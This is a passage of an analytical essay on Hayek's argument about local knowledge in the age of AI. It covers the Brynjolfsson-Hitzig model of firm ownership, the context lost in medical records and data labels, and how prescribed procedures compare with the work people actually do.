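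Suppose a cannery could switch to aluminium for an extra two cents a can, while a solder manufacturer has no substitute for tin. If the tin in each can then costs three cents more, the cannery switches and the solder manufacturer keeps buying, so the tin goes to the firm that would find it harder to replace. The cannery's manager uses what she knows about the cost of switching without having to report it to anyone. She also has a reason to act on it because, as *Friedrich Hayek's Economy of Knowledge* points out, a price both signals scarcity and gives people a motive to respond.

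A buyer cannot tell from the price why tin has become scarce. Hayek counted this as an advantage, because people can respond correctly while knowing very little. But the cause can matter, since rebuilding a cannery's production line for aluminium would be a mistake if a strike had closed the mine for only a week. Prices also leave out needs that nobody can afford to meet and harms that nobody is charged for. In *New Paper*, the economist Lynne Kiesling makes the limited claim that prices communicate some private knowledge and so serve as "knowledge surrogates". In a column for VoxEU, Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi dispute that Hayek's support for free markets follows logically from his account of how the economy works. A person can accept his account of dispersed knowledge and still support regulating the people who hold that knowledge.

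Within an organisation, people may have no prices to guide them. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, quotes Oliver Williamson's view that prices often convey too little for people to rely on them, which is one reason why firms exist and managers give orders. The nurse on the ward sees no price for a bed. She knows about this patient and his daughter, but she may not know that someone in the emergency department has waited nine hours for a bed. Hayek himself wrote that the person on the spot "cannot decide solely on the basis of his limited but intimate knowledge".

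His case for local decisions therefore applies to a hospital only if staff have a signal that serves the same function as a price, a condition people easily forget. The discharge software could provide that signal by showing what a bed-day is worth that morning, given the queue and the cancelled operations, and leave the nurse to weigh it against what she knows.

A shipper who keeps misjudging which ships have room loses money and eventually goes out of business, whereas a nurse who does the same with discharges loses nothing. Sperber and colleagues found that her team may never even hear how the patients got on. So even if markets make good use of local knowledge, this is little evidence that a nurse with discretion will.

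Large firms have long tried to bring local knowledge to the centre. Davidson retells the historian Richard Langlois's account of General Motors, which discovered during a downturn in 1924 that it had no reliable data on sales of its own cars. Alfred Sloan, its president, had dealers send in reports and hired an outside firm to supply figures on new registrations. Davidson takes the episode as evidence that a firm can't plan internally without information from outside markets. It is also an example of headquarters learning what its dealers knew by asking them.

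### Who should own the café

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to Hayek's conclusion if AI lets headquarters collect far more of what local people know. Their model uses a theory of the firm in which ownership matters because contracts can't cover everything.

Suppose a chain has a headquarters and two cafés, each with a manager. Each manager can put effort into learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat, but no contract can specify the right amount of effort. The parties first agree on who will own the cafés. Each then chooses how much effort to make and bears its full cost. Finally, they divide the income, and anyone who could earn a lot without the others can bargain for a larger share.

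The model divides the income by the Shapley value, a standard rule from game theory. The rule supposes that the three parties arrive one at a time, and gives each the amount its arrival adds to the total, averaged over all six possible orders. The two managers can't work together without headquarters, so a manager who arrives before headquarters adds only what she can earn alone. This happens in three of the orders. In one order she arrives after headquarters but before the other manager, and in two she arrives last. When she considers making more effort, she therefore gives a weight of 1/2 to what it would yield if she worked alone, 1/6 to what it would yield with headquarters only, and 1/3 to what it would yield with everyone.

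Two numbers describe the business. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the return on a little extra effort when headquarters directs both cafés together, divided by the return when only one is available, and is at least 1. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the return from working with headquarters that a manager could get from her café alone, and runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose that headquarters cannot acquire what the managers know. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assume that a café produces nothing unless someone with knowledge of its neighbourhood takes part. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, then, it can't use the second one when it is working with only the first manager, and it gets no gain from coordination. Write v for what a little extra effort yields when a manager works with headquarters and her own café. Leaving out the part that comes from all three working together, which is the same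 whoever owns the cafés, her reward for that effort is:

- v/6 if headquarters owns her café
- v/6 + αv/2 if she owns it

The additional αv/2 comes from her fallback, since she keeps the ovens if negotiations with the chain fail and can still sell the pastries her neighbours like. Headquarters has the same incentives under either form of ownership. Local ownership therefore produces more in total (Proposition 2), as long as she could earn something on her own.

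Now suppose that software has learned what she knows, so that headquarters can own the knowledge along with the ovens. The second café remains usable without its manager, and central ownership gives the first manager a reward of λv/6. This is larger than v/6 + αv/2 whenever

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters also has more reason to work hard when it owns the cafés. So if the inequality holds, everyone works harder under central ownership. This raises the total surplus, because people do too little when the effort is all theirs but part of the benefit goes to others (Proposition 1). If a manager could get 20% of the return on her own, λ would have to exceed 1.6, so coordination would have to raise the productivity of her effort by more than 60%.

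Brynjolfsson and Hitzig present the result for non-transferable knowledge as a formal version of Hayek's intuition. But Hayek worried that a distant planner would decide without the relevant facts, while in the model local ownership is better because it gives the manager a stronger reason to learn those facts. The result also depends on the assumption that a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge. If a replacement could run it fairly well from a manual, headquarters would keep some of the gain from coordination, and central ownership might be better.

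Knowledge in the model doesn't go out of date either, although local knowledge usually does. A program that learns this year's tastes will need next year's too, and a manager who no longer owns the café has less reason to find out what they are. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study a related danger in a model where good decisions need both shared general knowledge and knowledge of one's own situation. Accurate AI advice improves decisions today but gives people less reason to learn. If the advice is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response, the shared knowledge eventually disappears. This is a theoretical possibility, not something they observed, but it suggests that headquarters could lose its source of local knowledge by relying on it too heavily.

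### How much headquarters can handle

Even when every fact can travel, someone at the centre has to make use of it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig extend the model to N cafés, of which headquarters can process only K. With similar managers, central ownership is better if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

This is Proposition 3. With two cafés and enough capacity for both, it reduces to 1 + 3α. With ten cafés and α = 0.2, the bracket comes to 1 + 0.2 × 11/9, or about 1.24. If headquarters can handle five of the ten, λ must exceed about 2.49. If AI lets it handle all ten, λ need only exceed about 1.24. A chain where coordination makes effort 50% more productive would pass the 1.24 threshold but not the 2.49 one.

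These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership is better whenever λ is above the threshold, but it could still be better below it if, for example, the effort of headquarters is especially valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig don't estimate λ or α for any real business, so the model shows the direction of AI's effect but not how many firms it moves past the threshold.

The figure of 2.49 also depends on the severe assumption that, under central ownership, the effort of managers at the five cafés headquarters can't handle yields nothing when they work with headquarters alone. If their effort yielded the ordinary v, without any gain from coordination, the threshold would be about 1.49. Limited attention at the centre would then be a much weaker argument for local ownership.

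Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that favour local decisions. People may remain better at reading faces and voices, and at handling rare cases with little data. Distance can matter even if machines make every decision, since a signal takes minutes to reach Mars and a rover there has to act by itself. Machines also can't write contracts that foresee everything, so a local system may need the authority to deal with surprises. Privacy laws can prevent a company from pooling data, and other laws require a human decision. People may also want a human judge to pass sentence, however good the software is. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy, though they think local decisions may keep an advantage in turbulent periods.

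They point to American retail as early evidence. In the 1980s, the Mrs Fields cookie chain took many decisions away from its shop managers. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017, while the four largest firms' share rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These figures fit the prediction, but most of the change came before modern AI and could have many causes. The figures also measure the size of firms rather than who makes the decisions inside them, and a huge chain can let its shop managers choose their own stock.

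### Knowledge can move the other way

The model assumes that the knowledge worth transferring starts out in the cafés. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that headquarters also has plenty of tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains. In a franchise, the manual already spells out many local decisions. AI could therefore give the owner of a single restaurant the skill in forecasting demand and managing stock that once required a large company, so the owner might no longer need the chain.

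Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards and make local ownership possible where it wasn't before, but they still expect centralisation to win where coordination matters a lot and a unit can do little alone. So the disagreement is partly about the size of λ and partly about whether anyone has to own the cafés to coordinate them. Goldfarb's examples are Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, which provide logistics, payments and analysis to millions of small sellers who still make their own business decisions. If a platform can supply most of the gain from coordination, that gain is no longer a reason for headquarters to own the shops.

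Goldfarb's argument also depends on AI spreading widely, as personal computers and the internet did. Chatbots have spread very fast, but a restaurant owner with an excellent chatbot still doesn't have the sales records of the chain's 500 other branches, and those records may be more useful than the chatbot for forecasting demand.

*The Future Worth Building Is Human* (2026), by the AI company Thinking Machines, draws on Hayek to argue that productive knowledge is scattered and constantly changing, so AI must also be distributed to benefit from it. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells tools with which organisations can train their own models. Still, the proposal separates local decision-making from human decision-making, which the phrase "man on the spot" combines. A model that a ward trains on its own patients and updates every day would be local but not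 human. Hayek's argument supports deciding close to the facts, and it supports leaving decisions to a person only as long as that person is the one who has the facts.

### Knowledge that people don't have yet

Some followers of Hayek think this discussion wrongly treats knowledge as something that already exists and only has to reach the right decision-maker. The economist James Buchanan made this objection in 1982 in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence*, arguing that people find out what they will choose by choosing, rather than bringing a finished list of preferences to the market. On this view, even an all-knowing planner could not reproduce the result of trade without the trading, since the participants "do not know until they enter the process what their own choices will be".

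Kiesling gives a more everyday example, which Davidson quotes. If someone asked how much you would pay for a can of grapefruit sparkling water, you probably couldn't say. You might refuse to pay $1.99 at an airport with a free drinking fountain, but gladly pay $1.49 after walking five miles beside Lake Michigan on a hot day. In *Markets and Machines*, Boettke and Giguère apply the same reasoning to prices, which they describe as outputs of a process of discovery rather than existing facts that an algorithm could collect.

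The example shows that a survey would miss something, but the purchase might still be predictable. A café by the lake can forecast how many cans it will sell on a hot Saturday from what earlier walkers bought, even if none of today's walkers could have named their price at breakfast. Davidson accepts that AI could make such forecasts. Buchanan went too far in calling the planner's task logically impossible unless one denies free will. A husband may know what his wife will order before she opens the menu, without making her choice any less free.

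The reply is much stronger for things that nobody has tried. Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, although its market research had consistently found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. It had no earlier buyers to learn from, and people came to want the device partly because it existed. Davidson's broader claim that AI looks only backwards because it learns from existing data is too sweeping, as the AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture shows. But mathematicians could check that counterexample with a calculation, whereas Sony could find out whether people wanted the Walkman only by putting it on sale.

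Someone has to run that test, but it needn't be the person closest to the customers. Akio Morita, Sony's co-founder, came up with the Walkman and pushed it through against the rest of the company. A central system can experiment too, by varying a price or a product and recording what people do. Galiani concludes in *AI at Your Side* that AI makes more central coordination possible in some areas and strengthens Hayek's argument in others.

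On the ward, the missing knowledge may be a preference the patient hasn't formed yet. The old man dreads his stairs, but until someone offers him the choice, he may not know whether he would rather face them today or spend two more nights in hospital. Until then, the nurse can't know his answer or find it in the record. A nurse can offer him the choice, and so could a screen beside his bed.

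## What is lost when events are turned into data

Even if the nurse asks the old man what he wants, the software can't use his answer until somebody enters it. Facts can disappear at several points between an event and a database, as the man's accident shows.

He broke his hip one afternoon in September when he slid down the embankment behind his garden while picking blackberries. He lay at the bottom for two hours until a woman walking her dog heard him. She knocked at his house, got no answer and rang for an ambulance.

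### From the embankment to the database

The ambulance crew noticed his leg, his pulse and how cold he was. The woman mentioned the unanswered door, but they were busy with a man in pain and hardly took it in. People mostly notice what their task requires, so some facts are lost before anyone decides what to record.

One of the crew then wrote up the call. She noted that he had been on the ground for about two hours, because lying still for that long can damage the muscles and kidneys. She was writing for the doctors in the emergency department, so she didn't mention the door, which made no difference to his treatment.

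A hospital clerk later chose a code for the cause of the injury. In the edition of the disease classification that American hospitals used until 2015, a slide down an embankment went under "other fall", along with falls from trees and haystacks. The code could not record the two hours described in the crew's note.

The discharge software receives the code, the man's age, his operation and the old entry that he lives with his wife. Anyone who knew the garden could have worked out from the two hours that nobody was at home, because the embankment is within shouting distance of the kitchen. But the software doesn't receive the two hours, and its builders have never seen the garden.

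The International Classification of Diseases, which countries use to compile statistics on causes of death, had separate categories for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair, a commode and playground equipment, but only "cliff" and "other" for falls in the natural world. A health official in a fruit-growing region could not have used the resulting statistics to find out how many people fell out of trees. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star concluded that the classification's designers cared more about the accidents of urban, industrial life than about rural ones. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen repeats the example in *The Limits of Data* (2024).

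A database that sorts events into categories loses the differences between events in the same category. Bowker and Star did not think this was a mistake, because a classification that kept every difference would need a category for each event, and nobody could use it to count anything. But somebody has to decide in advance which differences to keep, sometimes for trivial reasons. In early mortality statistics, the number of lines on the form limited how many causes of death could be recorded for each person.

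People can fix a particular gap. The classification American hospitals use, for example, now has a code for falling down an embankment, although the code still leaves out the two hours. Such fixes are slow because a new international category requires hundreds of national offices to change their forms, and it makes new figures harder to compare with old ones.

### Grades and acres

Nguyen thinks that data lose context because they are meant to be understood by strangers. He borrows the historian Theodore Porter's idea that information is "communication with people who are unknown to one another". Strangers share little background, so data for them have to make sense without it. This makes data portable, so that people elsewhere can use them and combine them with other data.

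His own example is marking essays. He gives each student several paragraphs of comments and a letter grade. In the comments he can judge a future journalist on her prose, ask a nursing student how an ethical theory would work in practice, and refer to things that came up in class. A dean would struggle to use thousands of such comments. She can easily average the grades, but she can't tell from a B whether the essay was original and careless or careful and dull.

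Porter takes the example of the "hide" from the economic historian Witold Kula. A hide was the amount of land that would support an average family. To measure one, an assessor had to know how fertile the soil was, how many fish were in the river and how much both might change in a drought. An acre is the same everywhere, and anyone with the right equipment can measure it. Suppose a family needs 60 acres of thin upland soil or 30 acres of river meadow. Each farm is one hide, but a distant government that taxes by the acre will charge the upland family twice as much for the same living. Societies tended to switch from hides to acres as large central bureaucracies replaced local government.

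The acre has what Nguyen calls mechanical objectivity, meaning that anyone who follows the procedure gets about the same result. This is different from accuracy. Many places set the drink-driving limit at a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, although some people are unfit to drive below it and others are still fit above it. The police use it because any officer with a breathalyser gets roughly the same reading.

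Losing context can be an advantage. An assessor who judged hides by eye could favour his friends, and Nguyen grants that trusting local experts can allow corruption. *The Bondage of Data Tyranny*, published in Issues in Science and Technology as a reply to his essay, adds that some 15-year-olds are responsible and some 45-year-olds are fools, but the law needs a dividing line to treat citizens equally. Universities hide students' names from examiners for a similar reason. On the ward, it might be better if the people deciding on discharge didn't know which patients were charming. So anyone who criticises a record for leaving out context also has to show that having the context would improve decisions.

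Nguyen also worries that institutions will treat whatever they can measure as their goal. But missing context can make a prediction wrong even when nobody has chosen a bad goal.

### Good reasons for bad records

Even well-kept records leave things out so that they can be portable, but many records are also missing information they have a space for. The American sociologist Harold Garfinkel argued in 1967 that staff often have sensible reasons for leaving these gaps. His *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (2000) is a German translation of the chapter in which he made this argument.

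Garfinkel and his colleagues wanted to know how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat, and they expected to find the answer in its folders. Extracting the information was so hard that they gave the work to sociology graduates and let them infer what wasn't stated. The folders for 661 cases nearly always showed the patient's sex, but they gave no occupation for 56% of patients and no education for 61%. The team gave up on income, family circumstances and who mainly supported the patient, because the folders contained too little information about them. A patient's motivation for therapy might well have affected who got treatment, but the coders could read it directly from the folder in only 28% of cases.

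Part of the explanation is the time and effort it takes to collect information. A clerk can see a patient's sex at a glance, but asking about occupation takes time, and taking down a whole working history takes much more. The staff also don't know who will want the information later. Garfinkel pointed out that the archive's defenders have to ask whether an item will have been worth the effort of recording it, which nobody can know when filling in the form. Clinicians also valued treating patients above paperwork, and being frank on paper could put their careers at risk.

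Even a conscientious clinician could distort a case when filling in a form. If a question allowed only "yes" or "no" and both were misleading, she might write a note in the margin, but this happened with so many questions and cases that she would have been writing notes all day. The meaning of an answer could also change while the form stayed the same, because the clinic had altered its procedures. A model trained on ten years of such forms would treat the old and new answers as meaning the same thing.

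Garfinkel's main explanation was that the folders had another purpose. He thought the clinic's staff kept them mainly so that, if anyone ever questioned a case, they could show that they had treated the patient properly. He called this a contractual use, and compared it with an actuarial record, such as a record of payments by instalment. Anyone who knows the rules can read such a record, and if the balance doesn't follow from the earlier balance and the payments, something is missing. Clinicians instead collected scraps from which a colleague who already knew the people and how the clinic worked could later put together an account of the case. A few words were often enough for such a reader, but a researcher looking for statistics found gaps everywhere.

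Garfinkel studied one clinic in the 1960s and did not test his explanation against a simpler one, such as neglect. He also suggested that this feature of medical records might be unalterable, which his evidence doesn't show. Staff recorded the name of the clinician at the first contact in 96% of cases, so they could keep good records of some things. They may have kept good records mostly of items that somebody at the clinic used. If so, a hospital might get better data on home circumstances if the nurses who enter the data also benefited from it.

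Outside demands for data can distort records. The psychologist Ginsberg, citing Garfinkel, describes such distortions as short-sighted adaptations to the conditions of care. He urges insurers and other payers to anticipate how their demands will affect the people who supply the data. The nurses who marked blood transfusions as finished while the blood was still running were adapting to such a demand.

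People who don't know how a file was made may still treat it as fact. Zimmerman (1969), in *Record keeping and the Intake process in a Public Welfare Agency*, asked how such files gain the authority of objective, impersonal accounts of people's lives and come to serve purposes other than the original one. On the invented ward, the entry "lives with wife" has this authority, and nobody using the discharge software can see that it is several years old.

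Insiders need records too, because data can reveal things that no one on the spot has noticed. In *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record* (Berg and Bowker, 1996), a newly arrived oncologist meets a cancer patient, Mr Wood, without his record. She can talk to him and examine him, but she is "without memory" and won't act until she has seen the file, which runs to some 120 pages. By leafing through its X-ray reports, she can follow in seconds how a tumour grew over several weeks, which nobody could have seen at his bedside.

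In one day's summary in the same file, the doctor notes that Mr Wood is eight days past the return of his bone marrow cells, lists two antibiotics and adds "Origin?", meaning the origin of his fever. Berg and Bowker point out that a summary of this sort can't be interpreted apart from the other entries.

### A thousand patients with the same record

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records, and 200 of them are readmitted. Of the 100 who have nobody at home, 60 (60%) are readmitted, compared with 140 (about 15.6%) of the other 900. The records don't show who has somebody at home, so the best a model can do is predict 20% for everyone. Like the old man's 12%, this is right on average but wrong for both groups.

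Collecting more records of the same kind won't help. The uncertainty in the estimate that comes from chance is

standard error = √(0.2 × 0.8 / n)

where n is the number of patients. With 1,000 patients it is about 1.3 percentage points, and with a million it is 0.04. The developers become ever more certain that the answer is 20%, and the prediction for someone who lives alone stays just as wrong.

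A new column recording which patients have nobody at home would help. Suppose the hospital can pay for nurses to visit 100 of the patients at home. With a prediction of 20% for everyone, it could only choose at random, and would reach about 20 of the 200 who are going to return. With the new column, it could visit the patients who have nobody at home and reach 60 of the 200. The other 140 would still be among the 900 patients it didn't visit. On the scale where 0.5 is no better than chance, the column would raise the model's accuracy to 0.625, which is about what nurses achieved when Miller and colleagues asked them to predict readmissions.

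A half-empty column is less useful. Living situation was missing for 55% of patients in one of the readmission datasets described earlier. If the same share were missing at random here, the hospital would know about only 45 of the 100 patients who live alone. The 550 patients with a blank would include 55 who live alone, of whom 33 return, and 495 others, of whom 77 return, so 110 of the 550 would return, or 20% again. If the hospital visited the 45 and chose another 55 at random from the blanks, it would reach about 38 of the patients who return. But if nurses tended to leave the box blank for people who were obviously well looked after, a blank would indicate a lower risk of return, and a model could learn that.

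The argument depends on the records being identical. Real patients who live alone may differ from the others in recorded ways, perhaps by missing more appointments or giving no telephone number for a relative. With enough records, a model can detect these differences. The example also assumes that the hospital learns what happened to all 1,000 patients, but hospitals often learn the outcome only for some.

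### Labels without the reasoning

A readmission can at least be checked. Many systems learn instead from experts' recorded opinions, such as a radiologist's judgement that a lump is benign. Developers call these labels "ground truth". Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina note in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (2023) that the phrase ordinarily means information known to be true from objective evidence.

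For their earlier study, *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months of 2019 in the radiology department of a large American hospital, following the doctors in charge of evaluating five AI tools. All five had good published scores. One that estimated a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray had scored 0.989 on the scale used for the readmission forecasts. But every tool disappointed in the hospital's own trials. The doctors saw, for example, that a tool for outlining brain tumours had included part of the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour.

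The doctors began asking where the labels had come from. A radiologist normally compares a mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and the profession regards failing to do so as malpractice. In the research behind the mammogram tool, the human readers had seen only the current image, because the developers wanted a fair comparison between people and software. An ultrasound tool worked from two cropped images, without clinical facts that the doctors considered very important. A label also leaves out everything but the radiologist's verdict, including the earlier images she looked at, the colleague she rang and how unsure she was.

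Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the tools captured the experts' "know-what" but not the "know-how" they use to reach a judgement. This is plausible, but the study doesn't distinguish it from other explanations. For example, the brain tumour tool was trained on cleaner images than the hospital's own. The mammogram tool's ground truth was biopsy results, according to its summary, so the missing earlier images may have affected the comparison with human readers more than they affected what the tool learned.

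The hospital's trials had a problem too, because they mostly scored the tools against its own radiologists. For skeletal age, the hospital treated the average of two radiologists' opinions as the right answer. But radiologists use different reference atlases and often disagree, sometimes even with their own earlier readings. Some of the tool's apparent errors may therefore have been differences between one hospital's habits and another's. One of the doctors admitted having no idea how good the experts were.

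The hospital kept exploring three of the five tools. One doctor thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so poor that almost anything would be an improvement. The labels gave the doctors good reason to distrust the published scores but didn't show that a radiologist would do better without the tools.

### Whether the loss is built in

Nguyen argues that the loss of context is inherent in data. The Canadian education writer Stephen Downes replies that this is true only of data gathered from many people in different settings, and that data about one person in one setting can keep the context. He suggests collecting all types of data and looking for patterns instead of sorting everything into classes.

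He has a point about storage. A modern land registry could hold the acreage, soil, rainfall and fish stocks of every farm, and software could calculate something close to the old hide. A university could keep Nguyen's comments next to the grades. But a forecast about one person nearly always depends on data about other people. A detailed diary of the old man's past year might show exactly how he lives, but he has broken his hip only once. To estimate his chance of readmission, a model has to learn from other patients, and their data must be comparable with his. The trade-off therefore returns, even if each patient's file is very detailed.

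Language models have weakened a different part of Nguyen's argument. His university's grading system has a small box for notes, but he thinks it "nominally collects and then functionally ignores" them. That was largely because no administrator had time to read thousands of notes, but a language model can read them. It could combine the two hours on the ground in the ambulance crew's note with the man's address and flag that he might live alone. It could also use the rest of Mr Wood's file to work out what "Origin?" meant.

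Such a model also makes it less important to choose the right categories in advance. A hospital that wanted to know how many of last year's patients had lain on the ground for over an hour could search its old notes, even though it never had a column for this. But the count would include only the patients whose notes mentioned it.

Some facts are never recorded because nobody noticed them, and others because the writer assumed that every reader would know them. A doctor may also leave out her suspicion that a patient's son drinks, since the family might read the file. Garfinkel found that competent readers of a clinic folder interpreted it partly through unrecorded episodes that all the staff knew about. A language model given thousands of notes from one ward might learn some of the ward's habits, such as what usually follows a particular doctor's stock phrases. But it would often be unable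 to tell why something was missing. If the notes never mention a visitor, there may have been none, or the staff may not have thought visitors worth mentioning.

Staff may also change what they write once they know software will process it. Garfinkel observed that a form doubles as a set of rules for whoever fills it in, and the same could become true of free text. A nurse who learns that the words "lives alone" delay a discharge might include them for a patient she wants to keep in hospital, and leave them out when the ward is full.

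The death of the old man's wife may be missing from the record simply because he told both the surgeon and the physiotherapist, and each assumed that somebody had already changed the entry.

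## The prescribed way of working and the work people actually do

The hospital could try to prevent that mistake by requiring whoever hears of a change in a patient's home to enter it before the end of the shift. This rule would be part of the prescribed work, the task as procedures describe it. Actual work is the task as people carry it out, which on a busy day might mean telling a colleague in the corridor and forgetting the entry. People who depart from a procedure usually say they had a good reason, and the case for discretion depends partly on how often that is true.

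### Taylor's one best way

Taylor (1911), in *Principles of Scientific Management*, wanted managers to find the best way of doing each job and have everyone use it. Frederick Winslow Taylor was an American engineer who had reorganised work at the Bethlehem Steel Company. He complained that workers learned their trades by watching whoever was nearby, so that a trade might have fifty or a hundred ways of doing the same thing. One of these had to be better than the rest. To find it, a manager should:

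1. Find ten or fifteen people who are especially good at the job, preferably at different firms.
2. Study the exact movements and tools that each of them uses.
3. Time every movement with a stopwatch and pick the quickest way of making it.
4. Cut out slow and useless movements.
5. Combine the best movements and tools into a single method.

This method remains the standard until somebody finds a better one. A planning department takes over the planning from the workers. It writes out each worker's task at least a day ahead, including the method and the time allowed, and teachers on the shop floor help them follow the instructions.

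Taylor wrote that managers lacked a large part of their workers' traditional knowledge, and he wanted managers to collect it and turn it into rules. But workers sometimes have a reason to hide what they know. Taylor explained that people on piece rates wouldn't volunteer their knowledge because they had learned that the employer would cut the rate if they showed how fast a job could go.

Some of Taylor's clearest evidence comes from shovelling. Labourers at Bethlehem owned their shovels and used the same one for iron ore, which weighed about 30 pounds a load, and for a light, slippery coal, which weighed less than 4. Taylor's team settled on 21 pounds as the best load, and the company began issuing eight to ten kinds of shovel to suit different materials. By the third year, output had risen from 16 to 59 tons per man per day, and daily pay had risen from $1.15 to $1.88. The cost of moving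 a ton fell from 7.2 to 3.3 cents, even counting the wages of the planners and teachers.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the method. Bethlehem also paid for results and moved out men who kept missing their targets, and its yard force shrank from between 400 and 600 men to about 140. Hand-picked, better-paid men would probably have shifted more ore even with their old shovels, but a shovel that held only 4 pounds of coal was too small for even a motivated worker.

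Taylor's argument is strongest where workers can't learn the answer from experience. A machinist cutting metal has to choose a speed and a rate of feed, and the best choice depends on twelve variables. Taylor's colleagues worked on the problem on and off for fifteen years before they produced a slide rule for solving it in under half a minute. A machinist who had made the same parts for a decade had little chance of finding the best settings by trial, because he would never have tried most of the hundreds of combinations.

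Standard methods also help beginners, who otherwise depend on the skill of whoever trains them. Taylor compared his system to the training of surgeons, who learn the best known methods under close supervision and can then improve on them. He wanted managers to test workers' suggestions, adopt the good ones everywhere and pay the workers who made them. He also thought that measuring a fair day's work would end the haggling over it. Standards can also make treatment fairer for the public by reducing the differences between individual nurses or judges.

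Taylor's case for taking planning away from workers is weaker. He held that the man best suited to a job was generally incapable of understanding the science behind it. Yet his procedure began with finding skilled workers and copying their movements, so some of them must have worked out good methods without the planning department.

### A photocopier with a plan

Taylor's system needed teachers to make the written instructions work. In the 1980s, Xerox tried to do without teachers. *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013) describes the company's worry that customers could use only three or four of a copier's functions, the same ones that rival machines had. Longer instructions risked overwhelming people. Someone reportedly proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first, which would have started Ryle's regress. Xerox instead attached an "expert help system" to a large copier. Users told the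 software what job they wanted to do, and it selected a plan and displayed the steps one at a time, moving on when its sensors detected the expected result.

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed first-time users of this machine, often in pairs so that they would talk about what they were doing. Her thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), published as a book in 1987, compares what the users said and did with the small part of it that the machine could detect.

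One pair wanted four copies of a three-page document. The display instructed them to put all the pages in the document handler, but they put in only the first. The sensors registered a document, so the machine made four copies of that page. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked, and looked at the display, which showed that the copies were ready. She took this as a yes, removed page one and put in page two. The job then stalled, because the software needed her to empty the handler before it could finish, while she expected it to copy page two.

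Suchman concluded that a plan is a resource for action and doesn't determine what people do. She compares it to a map, which can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller can also look around. She also contrasts a European navigator, who plots a course and tries to stay on it, with a navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, who sets off for an island and steers by the wind, the waves and the stars. The Trukese navigator can point to the island at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman argues that everyone acts more like him than they think, because even the European has to deal with the sea as he finds it. She still sees a use for plans, and in a later remark that appears in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, she calls a plan "something you refer to along the way".

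The story of the three pages is poor evidence for preferring practice to procedure, though. The instruction was correct, and the users went wrong because they followed habit instead of consulting it. Older copiers took one page at a time, and Suchman infers that the users thought they already knew what to do. The episode does show how little the machine could detect. A human helper would have heard the question and put things right at once, and software with a microphone and a language model might do so now.

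### Repairing copiers with stories

Suchman's users were beginners, whereas Julian Orr, an anthropologist at the same Xerox research centre who had worked as a technician, studied the people who repaired the copiers. *Talking about Machines* (1996) describes their manuals, which set out a series of tests to get from an error code to a repair. The technicians used the manuals, but these worked only for faults that their writers had foreseen.

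In Orr's best-known case, a technician and a more senior specialist spent hours on a machine whose error code pointed to the wrong part. After they ran out of useful things to try in the manual, they told each other about similar faults they had seen and ran tests that the stories suggested. Eventually the machine produced a second code, which led them to a short circuit in a different component. The first code was misleading because a redesigned circuit board had changed the code that this fault produced. They later told the story to colleagues, who would then know where to look.

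Orr did not measure whether technicians who swapped stories fixed machines faster than those who relied on the manual. Once somebody had found the missing fact, one sentence in the manual would have been enough to record it, as with the short lead in Collins's laser. It is harder to write down how to recognise which of a dozen remembered faults resembles the current one.

### Spruce trees and taxi drivers

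The political scientist James Scott made a similar argument about whole countries in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He borrowed the Greek word *metis* for the practical skill of responding to changing surroundings. One of his examples is the Native American advice to plant maize when the oak leaves are as big as a squirrel's ear. Oaks leaf later in a cold spring, so a farmer who watches them will wait instead of planting too early on a date from an almanac. Metis is a wider category than tacit knowledge because it includes advice like this, which can be put into words.

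Scott begins with forestry in Prussia and Saxony in the late 18th century. Officials wanted a steady income from timber, so foresters measured how much wood a standard tree would yield and replaced mixed woodland with rows of Norway spruce, all the same age. The first crop grew very well, in soil that the old forest had enriched. After two or three generations of trees, yields had fallen, by 20 to 30% on one estimate that Scott cites. The foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and other species, which had done much to renew the soil and keep pests in check. Their successors put up nesting boxes and brought in ant colonies to replace some of what had been lost.

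The forests are weaker evidence for metis than they seem. A generation of spruce takes most of a century to grow, so no villager had seen what three generations would do to the soil. Villagers did know many uses of the old forest, such as grazing and firewood, which the plans ignored. But Scott's account doesn't show that anyone there foresaw the fall in yields, and the explanation came largely from scientists. The case better supports caution about removing things whose function nobody understands, which may include some workers' habits. Scott also accepts that new techniques can make practical knowledge obsolete, just as matches left few people needing to know how to light a fire with a flint.

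Scott's evidence from work-to-rule, a protest in which workers cause disruption by following every rule, is more direct. He describes Paris taxi drivers who obey the traffic code to the letter and bring traffic to a standstill. Workers in a dispute with Caterpillar, the maker of construction machinery, went back to the engineers' official procedures, knowing that this would make the work slower and worse. If those procedures had been complete, following them would have done no harm.

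Work-to-rule shows that departures from the rules, taken together, keep the work moving, but it can't show which of them depend on skill. A taxi driver, for example, may normally save time by speeding, which takes no special knowledge and puts other people at risk. People in a dispute also choose the most obstructive reading of each rule, which adds to the delay.

### Doctors who depart from a guideline

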